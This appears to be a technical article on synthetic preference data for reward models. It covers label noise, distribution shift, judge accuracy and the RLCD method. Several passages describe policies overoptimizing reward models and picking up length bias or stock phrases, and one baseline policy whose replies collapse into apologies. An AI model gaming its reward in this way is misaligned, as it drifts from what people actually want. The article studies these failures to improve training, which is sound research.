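# Distribution shift and label noise in synthetic preference data for reward models

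## What a reward model is trained on and what it must judge

A reward model is a language model adapted to score a response to a prompt with a single number. A higher score should mean that people would like the response better. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or harmless answer, so developers collect preference pairs (two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the preferred one) and fit the reward model to them. Human annotators supplied the labels at first. In synthetic preference data, a language model supplies them, or the method used to produce the two responses determines them in advance.

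Synthetic preference data can have wrong labels, and its responses can differ from the ones the reward model will later have to score. Fixing both problems at once is difficult because the most direct way to get accurate labels is to pair responses of very different quality, and a language model sampled twice on the same prompt rarely produces such a pair.

### From prompts to scores

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual pipeline in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example prompts and replies. They then sample two replies per prompt from the fine-tuned model, ask people to pick the better one, and train a reward model on the choices. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an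 algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. A developer can also use the scores without changing the policy's weights, which avoids the compute needed for training. In best-of-N sampling, the developer samples N responses from the policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. In both training and best-of-N sampling, the reward model scores text that the policy has just written, which may differ from the text the reward model was trained on.

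The approach works because both people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book). But a comparison shows only which response is better, so the preferred one may still be wrong. Lambert notes that models can learn even from well-labelled pairs in which both answers are incorrect.

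### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To turn comparisons into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

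Suppose the reward model gives one response 1.2 and the other 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model predicts that the first response would win about 69% of comparisons. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction. The RLHF Book explains that adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

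Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. With $y_+$ for the preferred response and $y_-$ for the other, the loss on one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_+) - r(x, y_-)\big)$$

For the pair above, the loss is 0.37 if the label favours the first response and 1.17 if it favours the second. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly a label affects the score difference during training. It is 0.31 for a label that agrees with the current ranking and 0.69 for one that contradicts it. If the reward model scored the two responses 4 points apart, these values would be about 0.02 and 0.98. Correctly labelled pairs with an obvious winner therefore have little effect on the reward model from quite early in training. Most of the remaining training signal comes from pairs with a small quality gap and pairs with a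 wrong label.

Developers build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with a small linear layer that outputs one number. According to the RLHF Book, they usually train it for a single pass over the data because reward models overfit easily.

### Labels made by machine

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. *Lecture 7* of Lambert's course estimates that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more per prompt, while the same judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. For the same reason, *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses an off-the-shelf language model to label the response pairs instead.

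Using AI feedback to label preferences goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022 for its early Claude models and which coined the term RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). Lambert describes a labelling step in which a feedback model receives a prompt, some principles from a written constitution and two completions marked A and B. Developers originally took the letter to which the model assigned the higher probability as its choice. More recently, they have let the model reason in text before choosing.

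*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the method that grew out of this. Developers start with a set of unlabelled prompts. For each prompt, they sample two responses, either from one language model twice or from two different models. They show both responses to a strong language model, the judge, and record which one it picks. They then train the reward model on these labelled pairs exactly as they would on human-labelled ones. The term RLAIF now covers much more than this, but below it refers to the basic version, in which the two responses come from the same kind of sampling and a judge supplies the label.

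*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) takes prompts and response pairs from Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, and replaces each human vote with a language-model judge's verdict. The labels are therefore synthetic, but the responses come from many different chatbots, so they would be a poor match for any single policy regardless of who or what labelled them.

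Lambert reports a rule of thumb from the early debates that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while machine preference data has low noise and high bias. A tired annotator makes scattered mistakes, but a model judge biased toward long answers errs in the same direction every time, so asking it again does not help.

### On-policy responses, label noise, distribution shift and coverage

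Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the policy typically replies with a short paragraph about blotting, cold water and wool detergent.

A response is *on-policy* if it comes from the current policy with its ordinary prompt. Two replies to the bare question, one suggesting salt and the other white vinegar, make an on-policy pair. If a developer adds "give an unhelpful answer" to the prompt, the reply is no longer on-policy, even though the same weights produced it. Lambert reports that work on preference data also uses the term more loosely, to include responses from the current family of models, such as an earlier checkpoint. He concedes that the need for such data is not well documented, although published accounts of Llama 2 and early Claude models describe repeated rounds of training that fit the idea. The strict sense is more useful for comparing methods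 of making pairs, because two methods may differ only in the prompt. A shifted pair is one in which at least one response comes from some other distribution.

*Label noise* is disagreement between the recorded label and the true preference. For example, a judge might pick the longer, more confident-sounding reply even though it recommends washing wool in hot water, which shrinks it. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) define noise as the probability that the observed feedback differs from the true preference, and they let this probability vary with the input. They work with scores for single responses, but the definition also applies to pairs.

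Label errors do more damage when they follow a visible feature of the text, such as length, than when they are random. If the first response in every pair is truly better and one label in five is wrong at random, the best-fitting score difference is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. The reward model is then less confident than it should be but still ranks the responses correctly. When errors follow a feature, the reward model can learn that feature, and more data of the same kind will strengthen the effect.

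*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of a judge's verdict that looks firmer than it is. In a conversation about damaging someone's reputation, two sampled replies both help the user do it. LLaMA-7B, asked which reply was less harmful, gave them probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58. It is hard to say which reply should have won, yet this verdict was more decisive than about 60% of the labels in the dataset. LLaMA-7B is a weak judge by present standards, but the comparison is hard mainly because both replies are harmful.

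Some pairs of answers also have no single "true preference". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists ambiguity separately from label noise. For example, one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long. No label for such a pair can be right for both users, and any measured rate of label noise will probably include some ambiguous pairs.

*Distribution shift* is the difference between the responses a reward model learns from and those it later scores. If every training pair sets a sensible answer against a curt dismissal like "throw the jumper away", the reward model can do well in training by spotting the dismissals. But the policy never writes such dismissals, and when it fails, it writes fluent paragraphs with one bad step.

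*Coverage* is how well the training responses include the kinds of response the policy produces. If the policy answers with a numbered list one time in ten and no training response is a list, the reward model has to extrapolate to score a tenth of the policy's responses, even if the training data matches the rest perfectly. A dataset full of text from other models is heavily shifted, but it may still contain enough of every kind of response the policy produces.

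Coverage formally requires, at a minimum, that any response the policy can produce has some chance of appearing in the training data. Ackermann and colleagues need this condition for their method. Language models always meet it in theory because they give every possible string a probability above zero. In practice, a response with a probability of one in a billion will not appear among 50,000 pairs, so coverage is better treated as a matter of degree.

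### A gap at the start and a policy that moves

Distribution shift arises at two times. Some exists before reinforcement learning begins, because the pairs came from other models, altered prompts or edited text. Sampling both responses from the policy removes this part.

More of the distribution shift appears during reinforcement learning, as updates to the policy move its responses away from those in the training pairs. Ackermann and colleagues describe the result, called overoptimization, in which the reward model's scores keep rising while human-judged quality stalls or falls. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also treats the reward model's growing inaccuracy on the current policy's responses as a common problem.

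Ackermann and colleagues argue that training finds the reward model that best fits human preferences on the starting policy's responses, and that a different reward model will generally fit best on a later policy's responses. The fit is therefore right for the first update and typically wrong afterwards, even with unlimited training data from the starting policy. They explicitly assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. If one did, enough data with full coverage would give correct scores everywhere. The assumption seems safe for any real reward model.

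The standard brake is a penalty on the distance that the policy travels. Developers maximise

$$r(x, y) - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_1)$$

where $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_1$ is the starting policy, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ keeps the responses in territory that the reward model knows, at the price of limiting how much the policy can improve. Best-of-N sampling avoids the drift, since the policy stays put. It still selects for high scores, however, and with a large N the winner is more likely to be a response that the reward model overrates.

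On-policy pairs thus remove the initial gap between the reward model's training data and the responses it must judge, but they don't account for how the policy changes during training. Shifted pairs might help with that, because a response edited to be better than anything the starting policy writes could resemble what the policy writes after a thousand updates. This resemblance would have to be tested.

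### Accepting some shift for better labels

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the label noise in RLAIF to sampling both responses from the same prompt, which often leaves them so close in quality that the judge's label is effectively a guess. Their method, RLCD, uses contrasting prompts to widen the difference between the two responses. They describe this as trading away examples near the decision boundary for more accurate labels.

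Shen and colleagues put the trade-off in terms of distributions. The usual recipe draws the second response from $\Pr(y \mid x)$, the same distribution that the language model has in use, and then has to predict the label. RMBoost chooses the label first and has a language model rewrite the first response to be better or worse. The second response then comes from

$$\Pr(y \mid x, y_1, l, I)$$

where $y_1$ is the first response, $l$ the chosen label and $I$ the editing instruction. This distribution differs from the policy's own, but the label is wrong less often because the rewrite aimed at it. Shen and colleagues attach a condition: the exchange pays when the shift is minor compared with the reduction in labelling errors. They do not take the constructed label as infallible either, and suggest an optional check in which a judge filters out poor pairs.

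The condition is sensible but hard to apply as it stands, because it compares a distance between distributions with an error rate, and the two have no common unit. The two versions of the trade-off also sacrifice different things, difficult comparisons in RLCD and resemblance to the policy's output in RMBoost. These losses often occur together, but one can occur without the other. West-of-N pairs the best and worst of N on-policy responses, which widens the quality gap using only text the policy generated. A light edit that introduces one factual error produces a close pair that the policy might never have generated.

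### What a practitioner has to decide

A developer building a preference dataset must first decide whether to make the pairs by sampling twice, by picking extremes from a larger sample, or by forcing a contrast with prompts or edits. The choice of labels is partly separate. The developer can trust a constructed label, ask a judge to confirm it, or pay people to label the cases that matter most. Lambert cites later work in which the best results came from sending hard comparisons to people and most of the others to a model. The developer must also decide what share of the pairs should be on-policy and whether to collect new ones once the policy has changed.

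Testing is the decision developers can most easily get wrong. A held-out slice of the training pairs is the obvious test set, but a poor one when those pairs are shifted. A reward model trained on strongly contrasted pairs may do very well on similar pairs and still rank two ordinary responses from the policy little better than chance. Detecting this failure requires on-policy pairs, including close ones, with labels more reliable than those of the judge that labelled the training data, and these are the most expensive labels to obtain.

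## How often preference labels are wrong, and what a larger quality gap changes

A judge is more likely to pick the better response when the gap in quality between the two is larger. How quickly its accuracy rises with that gap depends on the size of its errors relative to the usual spread in quality between responses. In an appendix to the RLCD paper, Yang and colleagues model this with normal distributions and report a few resulting numbers, some of them simulated. Short formulas reproduce these numbers and show more clearly what changes when the judge improves.

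### A judge comparing two responses to the same prompt

In the Gaussian model, the true quality of each response $o$ is a single number, $A(o)$. Responses sampled with a prompt $p$ have normally distributed qualities with mean $\mu(p)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_G$. The judge estimates each quality with a normally distributed error that has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_D$. The judge picks the response with the higher estimate.

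In RLAIF, both responses come from the same prompt, so the means cancel. The difference in true quality is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_G u$ and the difference between the judge's two errors is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_D v$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables. The label is correct when adding the error difference to the quality difference doesn't change the sign of the quality difference.

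Now plot $u$ and $v$ as the coordinates of a point. Their joint distribution looks the same in every direction, so the probability of landing in a wedge with its tip at the origin is the wedge's angle divided by $2\pi$. When $u$ is positive, the label is correct if $v > -(\sigma_G/\sigma_D)\,u$. These points fill a wedge of angle $\pi/2 + \arctan(\sigma_G/\sigma_D)$, and the negative values of $u$ give a second wedge of the same size. Together they give

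$$P(\text{judge correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_D}$$

When the spreads are equal, the arctangent is $\pi/4$ and the accuracy is 0.75. Yang and colleagues use this case because the same language model writes and judges the responses.

The judge's accuracy varies widely around the average, depending on the quality gap between the two responses. For a pair with gap $d$, the judge is right with probability $\Phi\big(d/(\sigma_D\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With both spreads set to 1, the judge is right 92% of the time at a gap of 2, 76% at a gap of 1 and 53% at a gap of 0.1. Yang and colleagues call a pair hard when the gap is at most 0.2, and in their simulation the judge is right on 52.8% of hard pairs. About 11% of like-sampled pairs (two responses drawn in the same way from one prompt) are this close.

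### Labels fixed by the prompts

RLCD drops the judge and records the response to its positive prompt, the one that encourages the desired quality, as preferred. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in mean quality between the positive and the negative prompt. The quality difference now has mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_G\sqrt{2}$, and the label is correct whenever that difference is positive:

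$$P(\text{constructed label correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_G\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

When two prompts produce responses with the same mean quality, the preference label is correct half the time. Accuracy rises to 0.98 when the gap in mean quality is $\Delta = 3\sigma_G$. It does not depend on the judge's error $\sigma_D$.

Close pairs are more surprising. Among pairs whose qualities differ by $d$, the positive prompt supplies the better response $e^{d\Delta/\sigma_G^2}$ times as often as the worse one, so the label is right with probability

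$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d\Delta/\sigma_G^2}}$$

For a gap of 0.1 and $\Delta = 3$ this gives 0.574, the same figure that Yang and colleagues found by simulating all pairs with a gap of up to 0.2. A label assigned without looking at the responses can therefore beat a judge on the hardest pairs. When two responses are almost equally good, a judge that sees only the responses has very little evidence to separate them, but knowing which prompt produced each one is still evidence about its quality.

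The table below works out both kinds of label with $\sigma_G = 1$.

| Source of the label | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, close pairs | Close pairs as a share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, $\sigma_D = 1$ | 0.75 | 0.528 | 11% |
| Judge, $\sigma_D = 0.3$ | 0.91 | 0.592 | 11% |
| Constructed, $\Delta = 1$ | 0.76 | 0.525 | 9% |
| Constructed, $\Delta = 2$ | 0.92 | 0.550 | 4% |
| Constructed, $\Delta = 3$ | 0.98 | 0.574 | 1% |

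Contrasting prompts produce far fewer close pairs than like-sampling, as the last column shows. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, like-sampling yields about 5,600 close pairs, and the weaker judge's correct labels on them outnumber its wrong ones by about 315. Contrasting prompts with $\Delta = 3$ yield only about 600 close pairs, so although the judge labels these more accurately, its correct labels outnumber its wrong ones by only about 90.

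With a better judge, constructed labels lose even their accuracy advantage on close pairs. At $\sigma_D = 0.3$, the judge labels 0.59 of close pairs correctly, and these pairs still make up 11% of its data. Constructed labels remain more accurate overall (0.98 against 0.91), but that lead comes from pairs with an obvious winner, which soon stop affecting the reward model.

Label noise does not necessarily disappear as judges get stronger, because the formula for the judge's accuracy depends only on the ratio $\sigma_G/\sigma_D$. If a more capable policy also writes more uniform responses, so that $\sigma_G$ falls to 0.3 along with $\sigma_D$, the accuracy returns to 0.75. Yang and colleagues expect both spreads to shrink with scale, and they suggest milder contrasts between the prompts for larger models.

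### Which assumptions are doubtful

Assuming a normal distribution is probably the smallest problem. Yang and colleagues note that any single-peaked distribution would work about as well. But if a policy refuses a borderline request half the time and complies the other half, the distribution has two peaks, and pairs of responses are either nearly tied or far apart.

The Gaussian model also assumes that response quality varies equally under the positive and negative prompts. That seems unlikely, because an instruction to be unhelpful can produce anything from a small omission to nonsense.

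A more serious doubt is whether the judge's errors on the two replies are independent, as the Gaussian model assumes. Two replies from the same policy tend to be similar in length, layout and tone. If the judge overrates bulleted lists and both replies are bulleted lists, the error is the same for both and cancels when they are compared. The formula then understates the judge's accuracy on pairs from the same policy.

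The assumption that each answer has a single true quality is also doubtful, especially for close pairs, because careful people often disagree about them. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two human raters and a judge guessed which of two answers a student with a given profile would prefer. The raters agreed with each other on 82% of the comparisons where the judge was most confident, but on only 55% of those that were hardest for the judge.

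### Label accuracy measured in RLCD

Yang and colleagues also measured label accuracy in their actual data. They trained a separate LLaMA-7B reward model on human preferences for the same kinds of prompt, then checked how often the recorded labels matched its rankings.

| Labels | Model generating the data | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF (judge) | LLaMA-7B | 0.44 | 0.56 |
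| RLCD (constructed) | LLaMA-7B | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| RLAIF (judge) | LLaMA-30B | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| RLCD (constructed) | LLaMA-30B | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Constructed labels score higher in all four comparisons, by 8 to 14 percentage points. Every figure is still below the 0.75 that the Gaussian model gives for a judge with equal spreads, so Yang and colleagues infer that the judge's error is considerable.

The helpfulness figures imply a much smaller $\Delta$ than the illustration's value of 3. Under the formulas, an accuracy of 0.66 for the 30B judge corresponds to $\sigma_D \approx 1.8\,\sigma_G$, and an accuracy of 0.74 for the 30B constructed labels corresponds to $\Delta \approx 0.9\,\sigma_G$. At that $\Delta$, close pairs would still make up about 9% of the data. The actual prompts apparently improved accuracy much less than the example suggests, and removed far fewer close pairs.

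The harmlessness figures for RLAIF are below one half, which doesn't fit the Gaussian model because a judge with purely random errors would be right at least half the time. Either the judge systematically preferred the reply that people would call more harmful, or the human annotators applied a different standard. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the annotators may not exactly match their own prompts.

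The referee is also a 7B model and makes errors. If its errors are unrelated to the labels, they move every figure towards 0.5 and make the difference between the methods look smaller than it is. But the referee, like any judge, is presumably more accurate on pairs with a large quality gap. RLCD's pairs have larger gaps, so some of its lead may come from the referee judging them more accurately. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

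### How accurate current judges are

LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B date from 2023 and were not trained to follow instructions, so their error rates are weak evidence about a judge that a developer would use now. But a year later, GPT-4o still did only slightly better than chance on *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024), a set of difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement of label accuracy by quality gap. GPT-5 first scored responses to Chatbot Arena prompts one at a time and then compared them in pairs. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, while direct comparison tied on 3.9%. Direct comparison matched the reference labels on 78.5% of the 3,662 pairs that the separate scores had tied but the reference labels ranked. Its accuracy rose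 from 66.3% for the smallest quality gaps to 94.1% for the largest.

In the Gaussian formula, 78.5% corresponds to a judge error of about $0.8\,\sigma_G$. GPT-5 is far more capable than LLaMA-7B, but its error on these pairs is still close to the equal-spread case. The comparison is limited because one scoring method had already failed on these pairs, so they are harder than average. Landesberg also uses the dataset's reference scores as given, so their accuracy is uncertain.

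In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) also find an advantage for direct comparison. They model a 14B judge's comparisons with the same kind of normal curve and report 4.5 times less noise than with absolute scores. A judge's $\sigma_D$ therefore depends partly on how the developer asks the question.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, come closest to the RLAIF setting. For each of 650 questions, they generated six answers with Gemini-2.5-Flash alone and, for comparison, another six with models of very different ability. Judges compared every pair in both orders. Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Inconsistency also limits accuracy, because a judge that changes its verdict when the answers swap places must be wrong in at least one of the two orders.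 If a quarter of pairs are inconsistent, at least an eighth of single verdicts are wrong. Human evaluators were also inconsistent, on about a third of pairs in the complex tasks.

Newer small judges are also more consistent when the quality gap is larger. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models compare school texts that teachers had ranked for readability. When the two texts swapped places, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the teachers' ranking and on 66% of the closest pairs.

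Some evidence about 2026 models comes from a different task, judging whether a single answer is accurate. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 was right on 97.1% of items overall but on only 63.1% of the ambiguous ones, which accounted for 52 of its 53 errors. On the same ambiguous items, GPT-5.6 Terra was right on 66.0% and the open-weight gpt-oss 120b on 83.0%, so newer or larger models are not necessarily better at judging hard cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that more expensive judges were not reliably more accurate than cheaper models from the same family. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79.6% of pairs from the medical benchmark HealthBench but on only 55.4% of pairs pooled from several datasets, so a developer can't assume that an accuracy figure measured on other data applies to their own.

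### Do errors on close pairs matter?

Brocai and Becker argue that much of this worry is misplaced. Under the Bradley-Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the difference between the two scores, so a mistake on a near-tie barely changes it. They simulated judges that all agreed with human verdicts 60% of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The recovered ranking got much worse as more of the errors fell on pairs that were far apart. Across their real judges, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs and 0.25 with consistency on close pairs.

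The argument is sound for ranking a fixed set of texts, where each text appears in many comparisons and random mistakes average out, but it applies only partly to reward models. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in a single pair, so mistakes have to average out across similar responses. The reward model must then rank samples from one policy, many of which are close in quality. Brocai and Becker also prefer a judge that breaks near-ties by length to one that misjudges pairs with a large quality gap. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a reward model trained on those near-ties can learn the preference for length, and reinforcement learning will then push the policy towards longer answers.

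### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose that people prefer the first response with probability $p$, and that a fraction $\eta$ of labels flip at random. The recorded label then favours the first response with probability

$$(1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) = (1-2\eta)\,p + \eta$$

As long as the flip rate $\eta$ is below one half, the observed preference is above 0.5 exactly when the true preference $p$ is, so the ranking stays the same but the signal is weaker. With $\eta = 0.2$, a true preference of 0.9 is observed as 0.74. When preferences are nearly even, detecting the better response takes about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many pairs, which is four times as many when a quarter of the labels flip.

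The Gaussian judge errs more often on close pairs, so its flip rate is not constant. Its errors are benign in the same way, because the probability that it prefers a response still rises steadily with that response's quality advantage. Given enough data, a reward model could recover the right order from such labels.

Experiments with deliberately flipped labels mostly support this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on four public preference datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, so it is generous to describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped, as the paper does. The predicted probabilities also moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies.

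Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a set of human-labelled pairs graded from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), and corrupted the grades in two ways. One of these, "systematic shift noise", moves a grade one step up or down with equal odds. It can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a preference. Even with every label corrupted this way, average accuracy on the RewardBench test set stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, against 0.84 with clean labels. The experiment shows that the method tolerates errors in the recorded strength of a preference, but it does not test errors that consistently favour some feature of the text.

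The second kind of corruption replaced grades with random ones. Accuracy fell to 0.80 with 25% of grades replaced, 0.76 with 50% and 0.72 with 75%. A random grade on this scale reverses a preference three times in seven, so these replacements reverse only about 11%, 21% and 32% of the preferences.

Errors tied to length or style behave differently from random ones. If the Gaussian judge with $\sigma_D = 1$ gives the longer response a bonus of 0.5, then on a pair with a quality gap of 0.1 it is right 66% of the time when the better response is longer and 39% of the time when it is shorter. The average is 52.7%, against 52.8% without the bonus, so a measurement of overall accuracy would miss the bias almost entirely. A reward model fitted to these labels learns quality plus a bonus for length. At a quality gap of 3, the same bias lowers accuracy on pairs with a shorter winner only from 98%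 to 96%, so a larger quality gap protects against systematic judge errors as well as random ones. Constructed labels avoid the judge's biases, but they introduce their own if the two prompts also change the length or tone of the responses.

Whether a judge's mistakes are systematic depends partly on how the developer collects the labels. When GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts, it chose the first text shown 97% of the time on the readability texts but only 3% of the time on a set of student essays. Randomising the order makes the errors from this bias random. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) distinguishes position bias from content bias by showing the judge pairs of equally good answers in both orders. If the judge picks the same position both times, it is responding to position, but if it picks the same answer both times, it is responding to something in the content, and randomising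 the order won't remove that bias. Hard items may be especially prone to one-sided mistakes. In the accuracy-judging task, 90 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's 93 errors on ambiguous items were too lenient. Uniform leniency would cancel out in a comparison of two answers, but leniency towards a particular style would not.

Human-labelled data also contains wrong labels that do harm. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's public human preference data. For each pair, they averaged the models' score differences between the response labelled as preferred and the rejected one. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the rejected response scored higher on average. They then sorted a validation set by the same measure and compared its labels with GPT-4's. Agreement was 0.956 for the 500 pairs with the largest average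 difference in favour of the preferred response, 0.544 for pairs with a difference near zero, and 0.164 for the 500 with the largest difference in favour of the rejected response.

New reward models trained on only the lowest fifth of the training data did worse than guessing, and flipping those labels improved the models. This doesn't show that the annotators erred systematically, because selecting the labels that ten models dispute would also collect random mistakes. A reward model learned almost nothing from the pairs between the 20% and 40% marks. Training on the strongest tenth, where the labels should be most reliable, did not produce the best reward model. Training loss on those pairs quickly fell to zero, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned surface patterns.

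## Building pairs with contrasting prompts and deliberate edits

A constructed label is correct whenever the two responses differ as intended, but the data doesn't train the reward model to ignore unintended differences introduced at the same time. The methods below use various ways to control what differs between the responses, and each can start from the same prompt, "How do I get red wine out of a wool jumper?"

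### RLCD's positive and negative prompts

For each ordinary prompt, Yang and colleagues write a positive and a negative version, and a language model answers each version once. The answer to the positive prompt is labeled as preferred, regardless of its quality. Reward-model training and PPO then follow as usual.

The two prompts differ by only a few words. For helpfulness, the developer adds either "(giving a helpful response)" or "(giving an unhelpful response)" after the word "Assistant" at the end of the conversation, and the model then replies. For the jumper question, the positive prompt might produce "Blot the stain, rinse it in cold water and wash the jumper by hand with wool detergent", and the negative prompt might produce "Wine never comes out of wool, so don't bother". For harmlessness, Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of such descriptions and drew one pair at random each time.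 They also attached the opposite description to the assistant's earlier replies in the conversation, which sharpened the contrast.

Yang and colleagues followed two rules in writing the prompts. The positive prompt has to be more likely to produce the desired attribute, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible. If a developer ignored the second rule and contrasted "explain carefully, step by step" with "be quick and unhelpful", nearly every preferred response would be longer, so a reward model could match most of the labels from length alone. Yang and colleagues think similarity often deserves more attention than the strength of the contrast, because a small hint was enough to separate the responses.

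Some side effects appeared anyway. When the descriptions mentioned politeness, the policy soon learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so Yang and colleagues removed many of those mentions. Length was harder to control. On helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with RLCD data from LLaMA-7B wrote 118 tokens on average, against about 35 for the RLAIF policy. Yang and colleagues think the policy learned that longer answers are more helpful. That is probably true up to a point, since 35 tokens is barely two sentences. But similar prompts don't guarantee responses of similar length, and Shen and colleagues found that the preferred response was usually longer in their own RLCD pairs for question answering.

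### RLCD compared with a judge

All the experiments used LLaMA-7B as the policy and as the starting point for the reward model. Only the model that generated the preference data varied, and it was either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B. In the RLAIF baseline, that model was also the judge. GPT-4 compared the finished policies' replies to 1,000 test prompts per task.

The table gives the percentage of comparisons the RLCD policy won. The last two columns are for a variant that uses the same responses but takes its labels from a judge.

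| Test | Against RLAIF, 7B data | Against RLAIF, 30B data | Against rescored pairs, 7B data | Against rescored pairs, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8 | 60.3 | 86.0 | 54.6 |
| Helpfulness on the harmlessness prompts | 71.0 | 55.3 | 75.8 | 53.2 |
| Helpfulness | 85.4 | 47.8 | 86.3 | 47.3 |
| Story outlines | 78.5 | 35.9 | 88.8 | 36.4 |

With 7B data, RLCD performed far better than RLAIF, and Yang and colleagues tested two possible explanations other than contrast. The first was that RLCD recorded a definite winner for each pair, whereas RLAIF used the judge's probabilities as labels. When they rounded RLAIF's labels to definite winners, RLCD still won 71% to 88% of comparisons. The second was that RLCD gained from the encouraging words in its positive prompt. When they sampled both RLAIF responses from that prompt, RLCD still won 71% to 90%.

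With 30B data, RLCD and RLAIF look roughly equal. GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's story outlines almost two to one, but human raters, who scored 200 comparisons per test on an eight-point scale, slightly preferred RLCD's. GPT-4 and the raters agreed on only 59% of the outline comparisons. On the other tests, the raters put RLCD level with RLAIF or slightly ahead. Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger baseline, in which the 30B judge was given worked examples before labelling. GPT-4 rated the resulting policy more harmless but less helpful than RLCD's, and many of its replies had collapsed into an apology and an offer to ask questions.

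The reward models themselves had a separate test, on 2,000 pairs with human labels from Anthropic's public data.

| Training pairs | Harmlessness accuracy, % | Helpfulness accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, 7B | 35.6 | 60.6 |
| RLCD, 7B | 52.4 | 64.4 |
| RLAIF, 30B | 45.7 | 66.2 |
| RLCD, 30B | 55.9 | 66.7 |

RLCD was ahead in all four comparisons, but with 30B data its lead on helpfulness was only half a point, even though its labels were 8 points more accurate. The lead may have been small because the judge's random mistakes averaged out over some 40,000 conversations. RLCD's pairs may also have contained fewer of the fine distinctions that people make. This experiment can't separate the two explanations.

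Accuracy on these pairs also only loosely predicts how the resulting policy behaves. The 30B RLAIF reward model agreed with people on harmlessness less than half the time, yet Yang and colleagues found that its policy handled harmful requests reasonably well. LLaMA-7B wrote none of the test responses, so the test doesn't measure how well either reward model ranks on-policy pairs.

### The same responses with a judge's labels

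RLCD and RLAIF differ in both their responses and the source of their labels, so if RLCD wins, either difference could be the reason. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's response pairs but replaced the constructed labels with labels from the RLAIF judge. Both reward models then learned from identical text, so any difference between the resulting policies comes from the labels or from chance in training.

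With 7B data, relabelling worked much worse than keeping the constructed labels, which won between 76% and 89% of comparisons, so LLaMA-7B was much better at writing a good and a bad reply on request than at telling them apart afterwards. With 30B data, the judge's labels were slightly worse on the harmlessness prompts, slightly better on helpfulness and clearly better on story outlines, according to GPT-4.

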